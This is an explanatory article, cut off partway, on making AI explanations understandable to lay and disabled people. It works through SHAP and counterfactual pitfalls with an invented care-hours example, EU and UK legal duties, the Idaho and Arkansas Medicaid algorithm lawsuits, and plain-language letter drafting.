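# Explaining AI systems to lay and disabled people through plain language, pictures and multimodal formats

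## What an AI explanation is and who it leaves out

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for telling people what an AI system does, how it does it, or why it gave a particular output. Engineers use these methods to check and repair their own models. Most people affected by the outputs are lay readers, meaning people without training in AI, and many of them are disabled. Some use AI as an aid. For example, blind people point phone apps such as Seeing AI and Lookout at objects to hear what they are, and deaf people read captions that services such as Otter generate from speech. Others are subject to an AI system's decisions. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) describes how people with cognitive and learning disabilities in Idaho lost part of their healthcare benefits because of a biased automated system. That dispute reached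 a federal appeals court as *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

An explanation can fail these readers because they cannot perceive or process it, as when a blind person gets a chart. It can also fail when they follow every word and feel well informed but come away with a false belief about what the system would do. Non-disabled people misread explanations in this way too, and a simpler explanation can make it more likely.

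### Three things a person may want explained

People may want to know how a kind of AI works in general, for example that a machine-learning model picks up patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. They may want to know how one system works, including which facts it uses and how much weight it gives each. Or they may want to know why the system gave a single output, usually the one about them. XAI researchers call an explanation of a whole system global and an explanation of a single output local. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, lists this distinction among the points that matter most when researchers evaluate XAI.

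Even a well-written explanation can easily answer the wrong question. If someone asks their council "Why did my hours go down?", a leaflet about machine learning won't tell them. Readers can also draw conclusions about a whole system from an explanation of a single output, without noticing that they are doing so. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which people made this leap.

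### The main methods

Feature attribution gives each input (or "feature") a score for how far it pushed one output up or down. LIME and SHAP are the two common methods. LIME makes many altered copies of the case being explained, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model near that case. The weights in that sum are the scores.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from the output the model would give on average, knowing nothing about the person. It then reveals the person's details one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. Because the order can change the size of the steps, SHAP averages over every possible order. The scores and the starting value add up exactly to the output:

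output = average output + score 1 + score 2 + … + score M

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to give another output. Software usually searches for the smallest change that produces the result the person wants and presents it as a sentence.

A saliency map is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If a model labels a photograph "dog", the overlay might highlight the ears and muzzle. Grad-CAM is a widely used technique for making these maps. Choudhury (2026) points out in *The Perceptual Gap* that lists of scores work only when there are few inputs, such as a table of values, which is why image models tend to get heat maps.

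### Ana's care hours

In an invented example, a tool sets weekly care hours for disabled adults. The average applicant gets 28 hours. Ana gets 22, and the tool's operator sends her a SHAP explanation: "dresses without help" −4 hours, "lives with a relative" −3, "seizures at night" +1. The sum is right, since 28 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 22.

If Ana's record is wrong and she does need help with dressing, the tool would give her 27 hours once the record is corrected. Almost anyone would cross out the −4 and expect 26.

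The tool is a linear model, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Needing help with dressing carries a weight of 5 hours, and 80% of applicants need it. For a linear model whose inputs are independent of each other, Lundberg and Lee give a short formula for the score:

score = weight × (this person's value − average value)

Ana's record has a 0 for needing help, and the average across applicants is 0.8, so her score is 5 × (0 − 0.8) = −4. After the correction her value is 1, and her score rises by 5 hours to 5 × (1 − 0.8) = +1.

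| | Record as it stands | Record corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 28 | 28 |
| Help with dressing | −4 | +1 |
| Lives with a relative | −3 | −3 |
| Seizures at night | +1 | +1 |
| **Weekly hours** | **22** | **27** |

The reader who crossed out the −4 gave Ana the average number of hours for dressing. That average is 4 hours (80% of 5), which the 28 hours already include, but no applicant needs exactly four-fifths of the help. A person who needs help with dressing gets 5 hours, one more than the average.

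An attribution compares a case with a reference point, while a counterfactual predicts the effect of a change. Ana could work out the 27 only because she has the weight and the 80% figure, which explanations of this kind normally leave out. She has neither for "lives with a relative", so she can't work out from its score of −3 how many more hours living alone would bring her. It would be 4 if a quarter of applicants live with a relative, and 6 if half of them do.

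The reference point is itself a choice. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores can meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model depends on it more. The proof assumes a rule for what the model outputs when only some of the inputs are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, stresses that the theorem leaves this rule open and that the choice has consequences. If Ana is compared with an applicant who is average except for needing help with dressing, the starting value is 29 and her dressing score is −5. If she is compared with one who dresses unaided, the starting value is 24 and her dressing score is zero. All three versions add up to 22. The version with −5 happens to suit her question, because removing the −5 does give 27.

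With more complicated models, the scores can mislead about direction as well as size. A different tool might increase hours with the number of falls a person has, up to three a month, and then reduce them on the assumption that the person will move to a nursing home. Someone with three falls gets more hours than average, so "falls" has a positive score, yet a fourth fall would cut the hours. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for any method, including SHAP, whose scores sum to the gap between the output and the average and which treats inputs separately when the model does. For models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a person who relies on such scores cannot count on beating random guessing about what would happen if an input changed. Raising an input with a positive score may lower the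 output, and an input with a zero score may still affect it.

This worst-case theorem shows that the inference fails for some models. It may work better for a given model, as it does for linear ones like Ana's, but a lay reader can't tell which sort of model they are dealing with. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input, running the model again and looking at the result. In Ana's case, the operator would enter the corrected record and tell her, "If your record said that you need help with dressing, the tool would give you 27 hours." That sentence is a counterfactual explanation. It leaves out why she is below average, which the scores do cover.

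### Do lay readers really make this mistake?

Xuan and colleagues tested how well 200 people in the UK understood explanations of machine-learning models. Of these participants, 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. The models predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. Participants saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how important each measurement was overall, a plot of how the prediction changed with two measurements, a counterfactual sentence, and the structure of the model. For each kind, they judged one statement that could be shown true or false from the explanation and one that could not, choosing between "true", "false" and "cannot infer". With the bar chart, the second statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The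 correct answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how important each measurement was but not whether increasing it would raise or lower the risk.

The researchers chose simple models and made sure that every explanation was perfectly faithful, meaning that it accurately reflected what the system computed, so the mistakes came from how participants read the explanations. When the explanation showed whether a statement was true or false, 85% of participants answered correctly with the plot, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model's structure. When it didn't, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% recognised that they could not tell. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times.

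Perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understood, was misleading. Participants rated the bar chart and the plot as easier to understand than the other two. Those who read too much into the bar chart were also more confident in their answers than those who saw its limits. Lundberg and Lee's claim that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself plainly did not hold for these lay readers.

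The study has limits. The researchers asked only one question of each type about each explanation, so the ranking may partly reflect how the questions were worded. The bar chart also described the whole model, whereas Ana's scores describe one output. The researchers asked participants about age, education, English and technical background, but not about disability. Participants with less education did worse on both kinds of question, which is a reason to expect the problem to be at least as bad among people whom schools have served poorly, but is not direct evidence about disabled readers.

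### Formats and barriers

Plain language is writing that lets its intended general readers find, understand and use what they need. Easy Read pairs short, simple sentences with pictures for people with intellectual disabilities, who usually check the text themselves. A multimodal explanation gives the same explanation in more than one form, such as text, pictures, sound, touch or sign language. These formats let more people take in a message, but they don't stop it from being misleading. For example, "You lost 4 hours because you can dress yourself" is short and clear, but readers are just as likely to make the 26-hour guess from it as from the table of scores.

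The barriers to understanding an explanation depend on the reader's disability. A cognitive disability is a lasting difficulty with memory, attention, language, reasoning or learning, and the term includes intellectual disability, dementia and aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage). To follow Ana's explanation, the reader has to remember 28, apply three numbers with different signs, and understand what an "average applicant" is. The memory load alone may be too much for someone with dementia, while someone with aphasia may manage the arithmetic but not understand the sentence.

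For people with sensory disabilities, the problem is usually the form of the explanation. Screen readers, which turn on-screen content into speech or braille, usually in a linear order, cannot read a bar chart that has no text version. Choudhury describes a "perceptual gap" that is widest for saliency maps. A blind person who asks an app what is in a photograph can see neither the photograph nor the coloured overlay on it, so they cannot check one against the other. Deaf people face a narrower gap because text serves them well and some explanations of audio models are already visual, although lay readers struggle with spectrograms, which plot the frequencies in a sound over time. Deafblind people can use neither pictures nor speech. Braille displays are specialised devices that many places lack, and there is very little research on tactile sign languages.

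Mental health conditions can make an explanation hard to use even when they don't affect sight, hearing or reasoning. A person's concentration may be good one week and poor the next. The AI's output may also be about the condition itself, in which case the timing and tone of the explanation matter as much as its wording.

### How accessibility entered the field

Attempts to make AI explain itself go back to the rule-based systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Mueller and colleagues recount that some of these systems could put their goals and strategies into words. Accessibility entered the discussion about forty years later. *Designing Accessible, Explainable AI (XAI) Experiences* (Wolf and Ringland, 2020), a position paper for a workshop on AI fairness for disabled people, is an early landmark. Catalogues date it to 2020, but SIGACCESS Newsletter's *Inside this Issue* (2019) lists it in the October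 2019 issue.

Wolf and Ringland raised two concerns. One was that the interface can leave people out. A common kind of explanation pairs a sentence with a highlighted region of an image, and a blind software developer who hears the sentence cannot see the blue box it refers to. The other was that people's needs differ and keep changing. Their first case was a system that monitors an older person living at home and is used by that person, their adult children, health staff and care managers. Over the years, a family carer may grow expert and want more detail, while the older person's cognition declines and they need less, so the system has to adjust its explanations for each of them.

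Their second case, an app for depression, raises a problem beyond presentation. A statistical model assumes that the past predicts the future, but depression often changes with a person's circumstances, so a day logged as "not good" need not mean a worse one tomorrow. An honest explanation would have to make clear that the model's logic fits the condition badly. Wolf and Ringland added that therapists sometimes hold information back for the patient's benefit, and that an automated explainer would have to make that judgement too. They argued from cases and did not test any explanations on people.

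For *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research*, Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues (2024) searched Scopus, Web of Science, the IEEE and ACM digital libraries, Google Scholar, Ei Compendex, CINAHL and PubMed. They used three search strings that combined words for accessibility or disability with words for explainability and for AI. After removing duplicates, they had 727 papers from 2019 to 2024, although their counts for the separate databases add up to 742, a discrepancy they do not explain. They kept eight papers after screening titles and abstracts, and four after reading the full texts.

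Wolf and Ringland's paper was one of the four. The other three covered making art and museums more accessible, conversational agents such as voice assistants, and a system that turns CAPTCHAs, the image puzzles websites use to screen out bots, into text. Only the CAPTCHA team had built anything, and Nwokoye and colleagues could not work out what part explanations played in it. They recorded no user assessment in any of the four papers. On this evidence, no research in those five years had tested whether a disabled person understood an AI explanation.

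The count of four covers only papers that addressed sight loss in the language of both fields, so it does not measure what exists for everyone else. Nwokoye and colleagues were looking for sight loss. Their specific search terms included "blind", "low vision" and "deaf blind", but none covered deafness alone, intellectual disability, dementia, aphasia or mental illness. They excluded a paper on an AI tutor for deaf and hard-of-hearing people because it did not serve people with sight loss. They acknowledge the narrow focus and ask for research on other disabilities. The count can also miss relevant work that uses other terms. The survey separately lists several studies, on audio description for instance, that bear on explanation without using the vocabulary of XAI.

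Choudhury's later search, which used broader disability terms, found little more. Of about 2,900 accessibility papers from four leading computing venues, 1,092 mentioned AI and 147 mentioned explainability or interpretability, but only five dealt with the subject. Five more from elsewhere brought the total to ten, most of them about blind users. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 XAI studies and found that they rarely included disabled participants. Choudhury's analysis, too, was limited to sensory disabilities. There is now a research roadmap for cognitive disabilities. Of the four papers in the 2024 survey, only Wolf and Ringland's worked through a mental health case.

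## Deciding what to explain and meeting the legal duties

Nobody can take in everything about an AI system, so whoever writes an explanation has to choose what to include. Organisations often start from whatever their explanation software produces. So Ana, the applicant in the invented care-hours example, received a list of scores from which she could not tell what a correction would do. Starting from what she has to do next works better.

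### Start from the person's next step

The writer first lists everyone affected by the decision or involved in it. In Ana's case, that means Ana, the relative she lives with, whoever helps her with paperwork, the assessor who visited her, and the official who would hear an appeal. For each person, the writer notes what they must be able to do after reading: use the result, check it, correct it, appeal against it or refuse it. Finally, the writer works out the least information needed for each action.

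| What Ana has to do | Least information she needs |
|---|---|
| Use the 22 hours | The number, the start date, and who arranges the visits |
| Check the decision | Each fact the tool used about her, in everyday words, with who supplied it and when |
| Correct a mistake | Whom to contact, what proof they accept, and what her hours would be after the correction |
| Appeal | The deadline, the grounds that count, who can help her, and whether any current hours continue meanwhile |
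| Refuse the tool | Whether she can ask for a person to decide instead, and whether asking puts her hours at risk |

The writer tests whether an item belongs by asking whether Ana could still act without it. The deadline stays because she could miss her appeal if she didn't know it. She can still do everything in the table without the 28-hour average, so that can go on a second page for anyone who wants it.

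The other people on the list need different things. Ana's relative needs to know which tasks the tool assumes a relative will do. The appeal official needs the weights and the instructions that the assessor followed. A short letter with fuller versions on request will serve them all better than a single mid-length letter, which would be too long for Ana and still leave out details the official needs.

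The weak point is that the operator decides what counts as necessary, and may sincerely conclude that Ana doesn't need to know how often the tool gets people's hours wrong. An advocate or a disabled people's organisation should therefore go through the list too.

### The six types of explanation

*Explaining decisions made with AI* can help check what such a list has missed. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote this guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI. *Part 2* of the guidance says that it is good practice and not a statutory code, and the ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed UK law. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation, which the right-hand column applies to Ana.

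| Type | What it covers | What Ana could get |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in non-technical terms | "If your record said that you need help with dressing, the tool would give you 27 hours," and why she is below average |
| Responsibility | Who develops and runs the system, and who reviews a decision | A direct contact for the review team, how long a review takes, and what the reviewer considers |
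| Data | Which data the system used in this decision, and which data trained it | The entries on dressing, living with a relative and seizures, each with its source |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether the person got equitable treatment | Whether someone with the same needs but a different ethnicity or gender would get the same hours |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How often human reviewers change the tool's figure |
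| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | Which visits 22 hours will pay for, and which it won't |

Each type covers both process and outcome. Process means how the organisation built and governs the system, such as how it checked the quality of its training data. Outcome means one particular decision, including which facts about Ana the system used. The ICO doesn't expect organisations to give every recipient all six types. It tells them to choose by context, and suggests that impact explanations often work best before the decision. Ana would have answered the assessor's questions more carefully if she had known that one answer about dressing was worth five hours.

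The data explanation helps Ana more than the rationale, though people who work on XAI tend to think of the rationale first. Her problem is a wrong entry, and she can spot it without knowing how the model works. The operator can show her the entry without an XAI method, but it also needs to show how the entry came about. "Dresses without help" might record what Ana said on a good day, what the assessor saw, or what was in an old medical letter, and she would respond to each of these differently.

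One purpose the ICO gives for the rationale explanation is to help people change their behaviour to get a better result. This purpose fits benefits for disabled people badly. Someone refused a loan can pay off a debt, but the equivalent advice to Ana would be to move out of her relative's home. A counterfactual explanation of a benefits decision should cover only recorded facts that may be wrong or out of date.

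### Asking people what they need

An operator who fills in these tables at a desk is guessing. Researchers have produced two sets of cards for asking people directly.

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, reviewed existing XAI techniques and kept twelve forms of explanation that they judged readable without technical knowledge. Three describe features: how much each one matters, how the output changes when one changes, and how several act together. Three use similar, typical or counterfactual examples. Two present rules, as text or as a tree diagram. The other four are background information: the input, the output, the training data and the system's performance.

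The researchers made a card for each form and filled it in for four tasks, in health, safety, finance and education. They interviewed 32 lay people, who selected and sorted the cards to build the explanation they wanted. A designer using the cards turns the users' selection into a rough prototype, shows it to them and revises it. Because every card corresponds to an existing algorithm, users are unlikely to ask for an explanation that can't be built.

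The study also listed strengths and weaknesses of different types of explanation. Feature attribution was simple to read but gave people an illusion of causality, which is the risk with Ana's −4. Similar cases were easy to understand because people already reason by analogy. Counterfactual examples helped people who wanted a different outcome but could confuse them. Jin and colleagues suggest that designers might show only the features a person can control. That would suit a loan applicant, but it could hide the entry Ana needs to dispute.

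*The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) added questions about how to deliver an explanation. It presents a deck with four groups of cards: content (such as a counterfactual or a comparison of cases), modality (such as lists, pictures or everyday language), frequency (once, gradually or on demand) and direction (one-way, two-way or among several people). Each group includes a blank card for the user's own idea. Sixteen people who used AI in healthcare, finance or management tried the deck in sessions of about an hour. They first chose, from an existing question bank, the five kinds of question that mattered most to them. They then combined cards into an explanation and described how it would fit into their working day. The direction cards would be worth using with Ana, who may want her relative to be able to ask questions too.

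Lee and colleagues report that the cards helped workers design explanations to suit their needs. But these workers used AI as a tool rather than being subject to its decisions, and the researchers recruited them by occupation, not disability. Neither card study shows that people understood the explanations they chose, and the experiment by Xuan and colleagues showed that preference is a poor guide to understanding. The cards are good for finding out which questions people have, but a deck of twenty abstract options would be a barrier for many people with intellectual disabilities, who may do better choosing between two finished letters.

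### What European law requires

Some content is compulsory, whatever users prefer. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. If it made an automated decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the decision's significance and likely consequences. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the result. Health data, which is most of what a care tool uses, has extra protection, so the organisation needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

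How much explanation "meaningful information" requires was disputed until the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the company that made it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. But the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

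An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her score on each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same score. The EU court instead held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that standard, because she could not be expected to follow either. The company could not use the complexity of its system as a reason not to explain it.

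The judges added that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The sentence telling Ana about the 27 hours is an account of this kind. The national court decides whether it is enough, so an organisation can't assume that one counterfactual will always do. The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement, and a friendly simplification that doesn't match what the system did, like the talk of equal weights, doesn't meet it.

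The right covers only automated decisions, although the same court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can itself count as one when a lender draws strongly on it. Article 15 also applies only on request, so it is least useful to people who don't know they can ask.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers notices, for example that a person is talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. Under Article 50(5), which has applied since 2 August 2026, these notices must be clear, arrive by the first interaction or exposure, and meet the applicable accessibility requirements. The accessibility duty covers the fact that AI is in use, but not the reasons for a decision.

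Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits and services. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. But it doesn't mention accessible formats, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a points table written entirely by officials may fall outside it. The GDPR covers automated decisions however simple the software is.

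Article 86 was also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 kept its date because it is in a different chapter, but an organisation could argue that the right has little practical effect until the classification of high-risk systems applies. People challenging a decision before then can rely more safely on the GDPR.

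### The duty to use an accessible form

Article 12 of the GDPR requires information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. In their 2018 transparency guidelines, European data protection authorities read "easily accessible" mainly as a requirement that people not have to hunt for the information, rather than as a disability provision. They also tell organisations that know they serve disabled people to take those people's needs into account. Article 12 also lets people ask to be given the information orally, which may be the simplest adjustment for someone who can't read a letter.

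The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is more explicit. Article 9 commits states to giving disabled people equal access to information and communications, and to promoting accessible technology from an early stage of its design. Article 21 requires states to provide information meant for the general public in accessible formats, in good time and at no extra cost, which would cover a leaflet on how a care tool works. It also requires them to accept and facilitate sign languages, braille and other accessible means of communication in official dealings, which would cover the decision in Ana's case and her appeal. The convention binds states, so a person usually needs a national law that implements these duties to enforce them. The EU, the UK and Canada are parties. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

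Canada has gone furthest in writing a standard specifically for AI. In 2025, the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada published CAN-ASC-6.2, on accessible and equitable AI systems. It covers disabled people as potential builders and overseers of AI as well as users, and it covers how organisations notify people about AI and handle complaints. The standard is voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes it binding.

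The same body funded CNIB's *Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Decision Making*, an Easy to Read summary from Canada's national blindness organisation. CNIB recommends giving explanations in accessible formats, such as plain language and text that works with screen readers, and having disabled people test AI tools during development. The summary reports no test of whether any explanation worked. It also shows how hard it is to make explanations accessible. CNIB puts the summary's reading level at grade 8.8, roughly that of a 14-year-old, which is too high for many people with intellectual disabilities. The description of its only diagram mentions arrows going in and out of a black box, but only the nearby text explains what the diagram means.

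### Idaho: an itemised budget that explained the wrong thing

The two best-documented disputes over explaining algorithms to disabled people come from the United States, where the plaintiffs relied on the constitutional right to due process and the rules of Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. In Idaho, Medicaid sets a yearly budget for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. After the state changed its budget formula in July 2011, many people's budgets fell, and the notices gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower, according to a summary of the appeal court's account by Midpage, a legal research service. The plaintiffs complained of cuts as high as 42%, Courthouse News reported. When they asked for reasons, the state called them trade secrets, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page by the ACLU of Idaho,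 the civil liberties group that represents them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described how the tool worked in its 2016 ruling in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. An assessor visited, filled in a form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and entered the answers into software. The software started from a constant and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for age, added $8,881.87 for the living situation, and continued in this way until it reached the final budget.

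The layout is the same as in Ana's table, and the state attached the calculation to the notice that it asked the court to approve. Judge Lynn Winmill still found that the notice made it very difficult to work out why a budget had gone down. The itemised list showed how this year's budget was calculated, but not why it had changed, which is what people who had lost money needed to understand. Because the state had altered the weights, the variables and the constant, someone's budget could fall even if nothing about them was different, and a list of this year's amounts would not reveal that. The notice's language was also unhelpful. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho quoted a passage from it in an earlier decision, and the first two sentences of that passage contain four citations of statutes and regulations.

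Participants had plenty of grounds to contest their budgets. The state built the tool from 733 records, after starting with 3,512 and discarding many as erroneous or incomplete. Its own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. While the state still offered human review of the tool's figures, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they looked at. The state then abolished these reviews without having checked how many people were getting too little.

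Contesting a budget was close to impossible without help. Officials would raise it on appeal only for "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined. They gave no reasons when they turned someone down at the first stage. The programme manager testified that the department didn't expect people with developmental disabilities to read the notices alone, because they had guardians and planning teams. Yet almost 39% had no guardian, and the department did not specifically pay anyone on those teams to work on appeals. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could manage an appeal without help.

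Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated due process. He ordered the state to plan how it would improve the tool, test it regularly and define "health and safety" in writing. He also required a plan for getting a suitable person to commit to helping each participant before the state confirmed a cut. That last requirement, which goes beyond anything in the GDPR, provides for people who cannot use even an excellent explanation on their own.

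Winmill also rejected the state's third draft of the notice because of a tick-box that let an assessor declare they had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. An assessor who had relied entirely on someone else's comments could tick it and explain nothing, leaving the person with no idea what to dispute. He proposed separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a compulsory explanation beside the second.

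### Arkansas: a letter that promised no change

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide instead. The algorithm used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, which provided between 6 and 81 hours a week (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Arkansas Supreme Court, 2017). Nurses could not move anyone to a different tier.

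A month before the state changed how it allocated care hours, it wrote to everyone on the programme to say that the programme's name was changing and that they would "continue to receive the same services". The official notice of the new rule mentioned the merger of two programmes and a higher rate of pay for personal care, but not the new way of allocating hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with all daily activities, went from 56 hours to 32. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 to 19. She testified that she had gone without food and had to stay in soiled clothes. By the plaintiffs' account of state data, the switch cut hours for 47% of people and raised them for 43%. It was therefore not simply a way to save money, which made it even more necessary to give each person the reasons for their own allocation.

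The state may not have been able to give them. In Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017), the plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said that the state's leaders didn't understand the system well enough to explain it. De Liban was speaking for one side, but others also found the letters inadequate. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that an administrative hearing officer overturned Ledgerwood's cut because it lacked an adequate written explanation. A federal judge found the same problem in the case of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose hours the state wanted to cut from 46 to 35.

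In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her claims about notice but rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards. The court barred the state from reducing her hours until it had explained why, but did not decide how many hours she should have.

The state court case was about a different duty, the duty to notify the public before adopting a rule. In 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting seven plaintiffs. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the algorithm for everyone because the notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services acknowledges in *Court ordered information*.

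The state then adopted an emergency rule with the same method. The trial judge held the state in contempt, but the supreme court found the emergency rule valid, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then a properly adopted permanent rule had been in force since October 2018, and the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) dismissed the appeal over the original rule as moot. In January 2019 the state moved to another assessment tool, which also uses an algorithm to sort people into tiers, according to the record of a later lawsuit, *Elder v. Putnam*. A duty to announce a system properly does little to make the system fair. The plaintiffs kept their care while the case ran, but they did not win a right to a person's judgement in place of an algorithm's.

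### Trade secrets and gaming

Developers and public bodies give two main reasons for withholding details. One is that a scoring method a company has spent money on loses its value if competitors can copy it. The other is that people who know how the scoring works will shape their answers to get more. In Idaho, the publisher of the assessment booklet made both arguments and called the second "teaching to the test".

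Winmill accepted that the publisher had a legitimate concern but found that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed it. Assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the booklet but not use it at their hearing, so they could not prove a mistake. Winmill limited disclosure to the pages a person needed to challenge the result, and a court order could keep those pages confidential.

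The same argument came up again when Idaho chose a new assessment owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). The state planned to give people much more than before, including every item discussed, the rating for each, and the key to the ratings. It wanted to withhold only the manual that tells assessors how to rate each item. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused to allow a blanket ban on disclosing the manual in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023). Someone who thinks an assessor misjudged their ability to deal with neighbours, for instance, can't show it without knowing what the assessor was supposed to consider.

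The gaming objection is strongest before an assessment, when a person could still rehearse the answers. It is much weaker once the answers are on file. The Idaho plaintiffs asked for the manual only after they received notice of a cut, and they pointed out that AAIDD sold it on its public website. Secrecy also reduces accuracy, because people who don't know what a question is for can understate their needs in good faith.

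The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because a vendor can stop supplying its tool. AAIDD declined to renew its contract and refused to let participants have the manual under any circumstances. According to ACLU of Idaho's page, last updated in November 2025, the state still had no fair new system, although the court had appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. People may have been right to insist on disclosure, but doing so may also have added years of delay. A public body can avoid this trade-off by requiring disclosure to affected people in the contract before it buys a tool.

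Courts can also check a trade secret without publishing it. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It struck down Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. This protects the company's method, but a person who never sees the decisive part must rely on someone else to notice errors in it. As an alternative, Dale suggested independent assessors, trained in the tool and with full access to its instructions, who could help a person challenge the result and testify on their behalf. This may suit many disabled people better than a manual would.

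## Writing the explanation in plain language

Once an organisation has settled what it must disclose, someone has to put it into words that Ana can use. Short sentences and common words help, but they don't guarantee this. Vecchiato (2022), in *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification*, recounts how specialists agreed on an international definition of plain language. They based it on what readers can do with the text, rather than on lists of recommended wording or readability formulas, which count things such as words per sentence. Vecchiato judges clarity similarly, by whether the text brings about the action its writer intended. For Ana, that action is to notice the wrong entry about dressing and ask for a correction before the deadline. A clear text can be longer than an unclear one, because the writer often has to spell out a step that experts leave unsaid.

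### Ana's letter, badly and then well

Suppose the operator's first draft reads like this:

> Based on your assessment, we have given you 22 hours. We started from 28 hours, took off 4 for dressing and 3 because you live with someone, and added 1 because you have seizures at night. Our model is 88% accurate. You can ask for a review under section 14.

The sentences are short and the arithmetic is right, but "dressing cost you 4 hours" leads Ana to expect 26 hours after a correction, when she would get 27. "Cost" also suggests that she started with 28 hours and lost some, although 28 is only the average. Because the draft presents the entry as a fact about her, she may conclude that the tool penalises people for coping well and never suspect a mistake in her record.

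"You get 4 hours less for dressing than the average applicant" would be accurate, but it still wouldn't tell her about the 27 hours.

A better letter starts with the outcome and what Ana can do about it, including the date. If she stops reading after three sentences, she still has what she needs most.

The reasons come next, and two or three are usually enough. The writer should check that they account for the outcome, because the inputs with the largest scores, which writers often choose, may all push the other way. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used the top three inputs to explain decisions against students, and in a third of those cases all three counted in the student's favour. Ana's three reasons do account for her result, since together they make up the whole gap between her hours and the average. A short list can also seem evasive.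 When Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, showed lay readers explanations that covered only the top inputs, some complained that the picture was incomplete. If the tool used other facts, the writer can say so and offer the full list.

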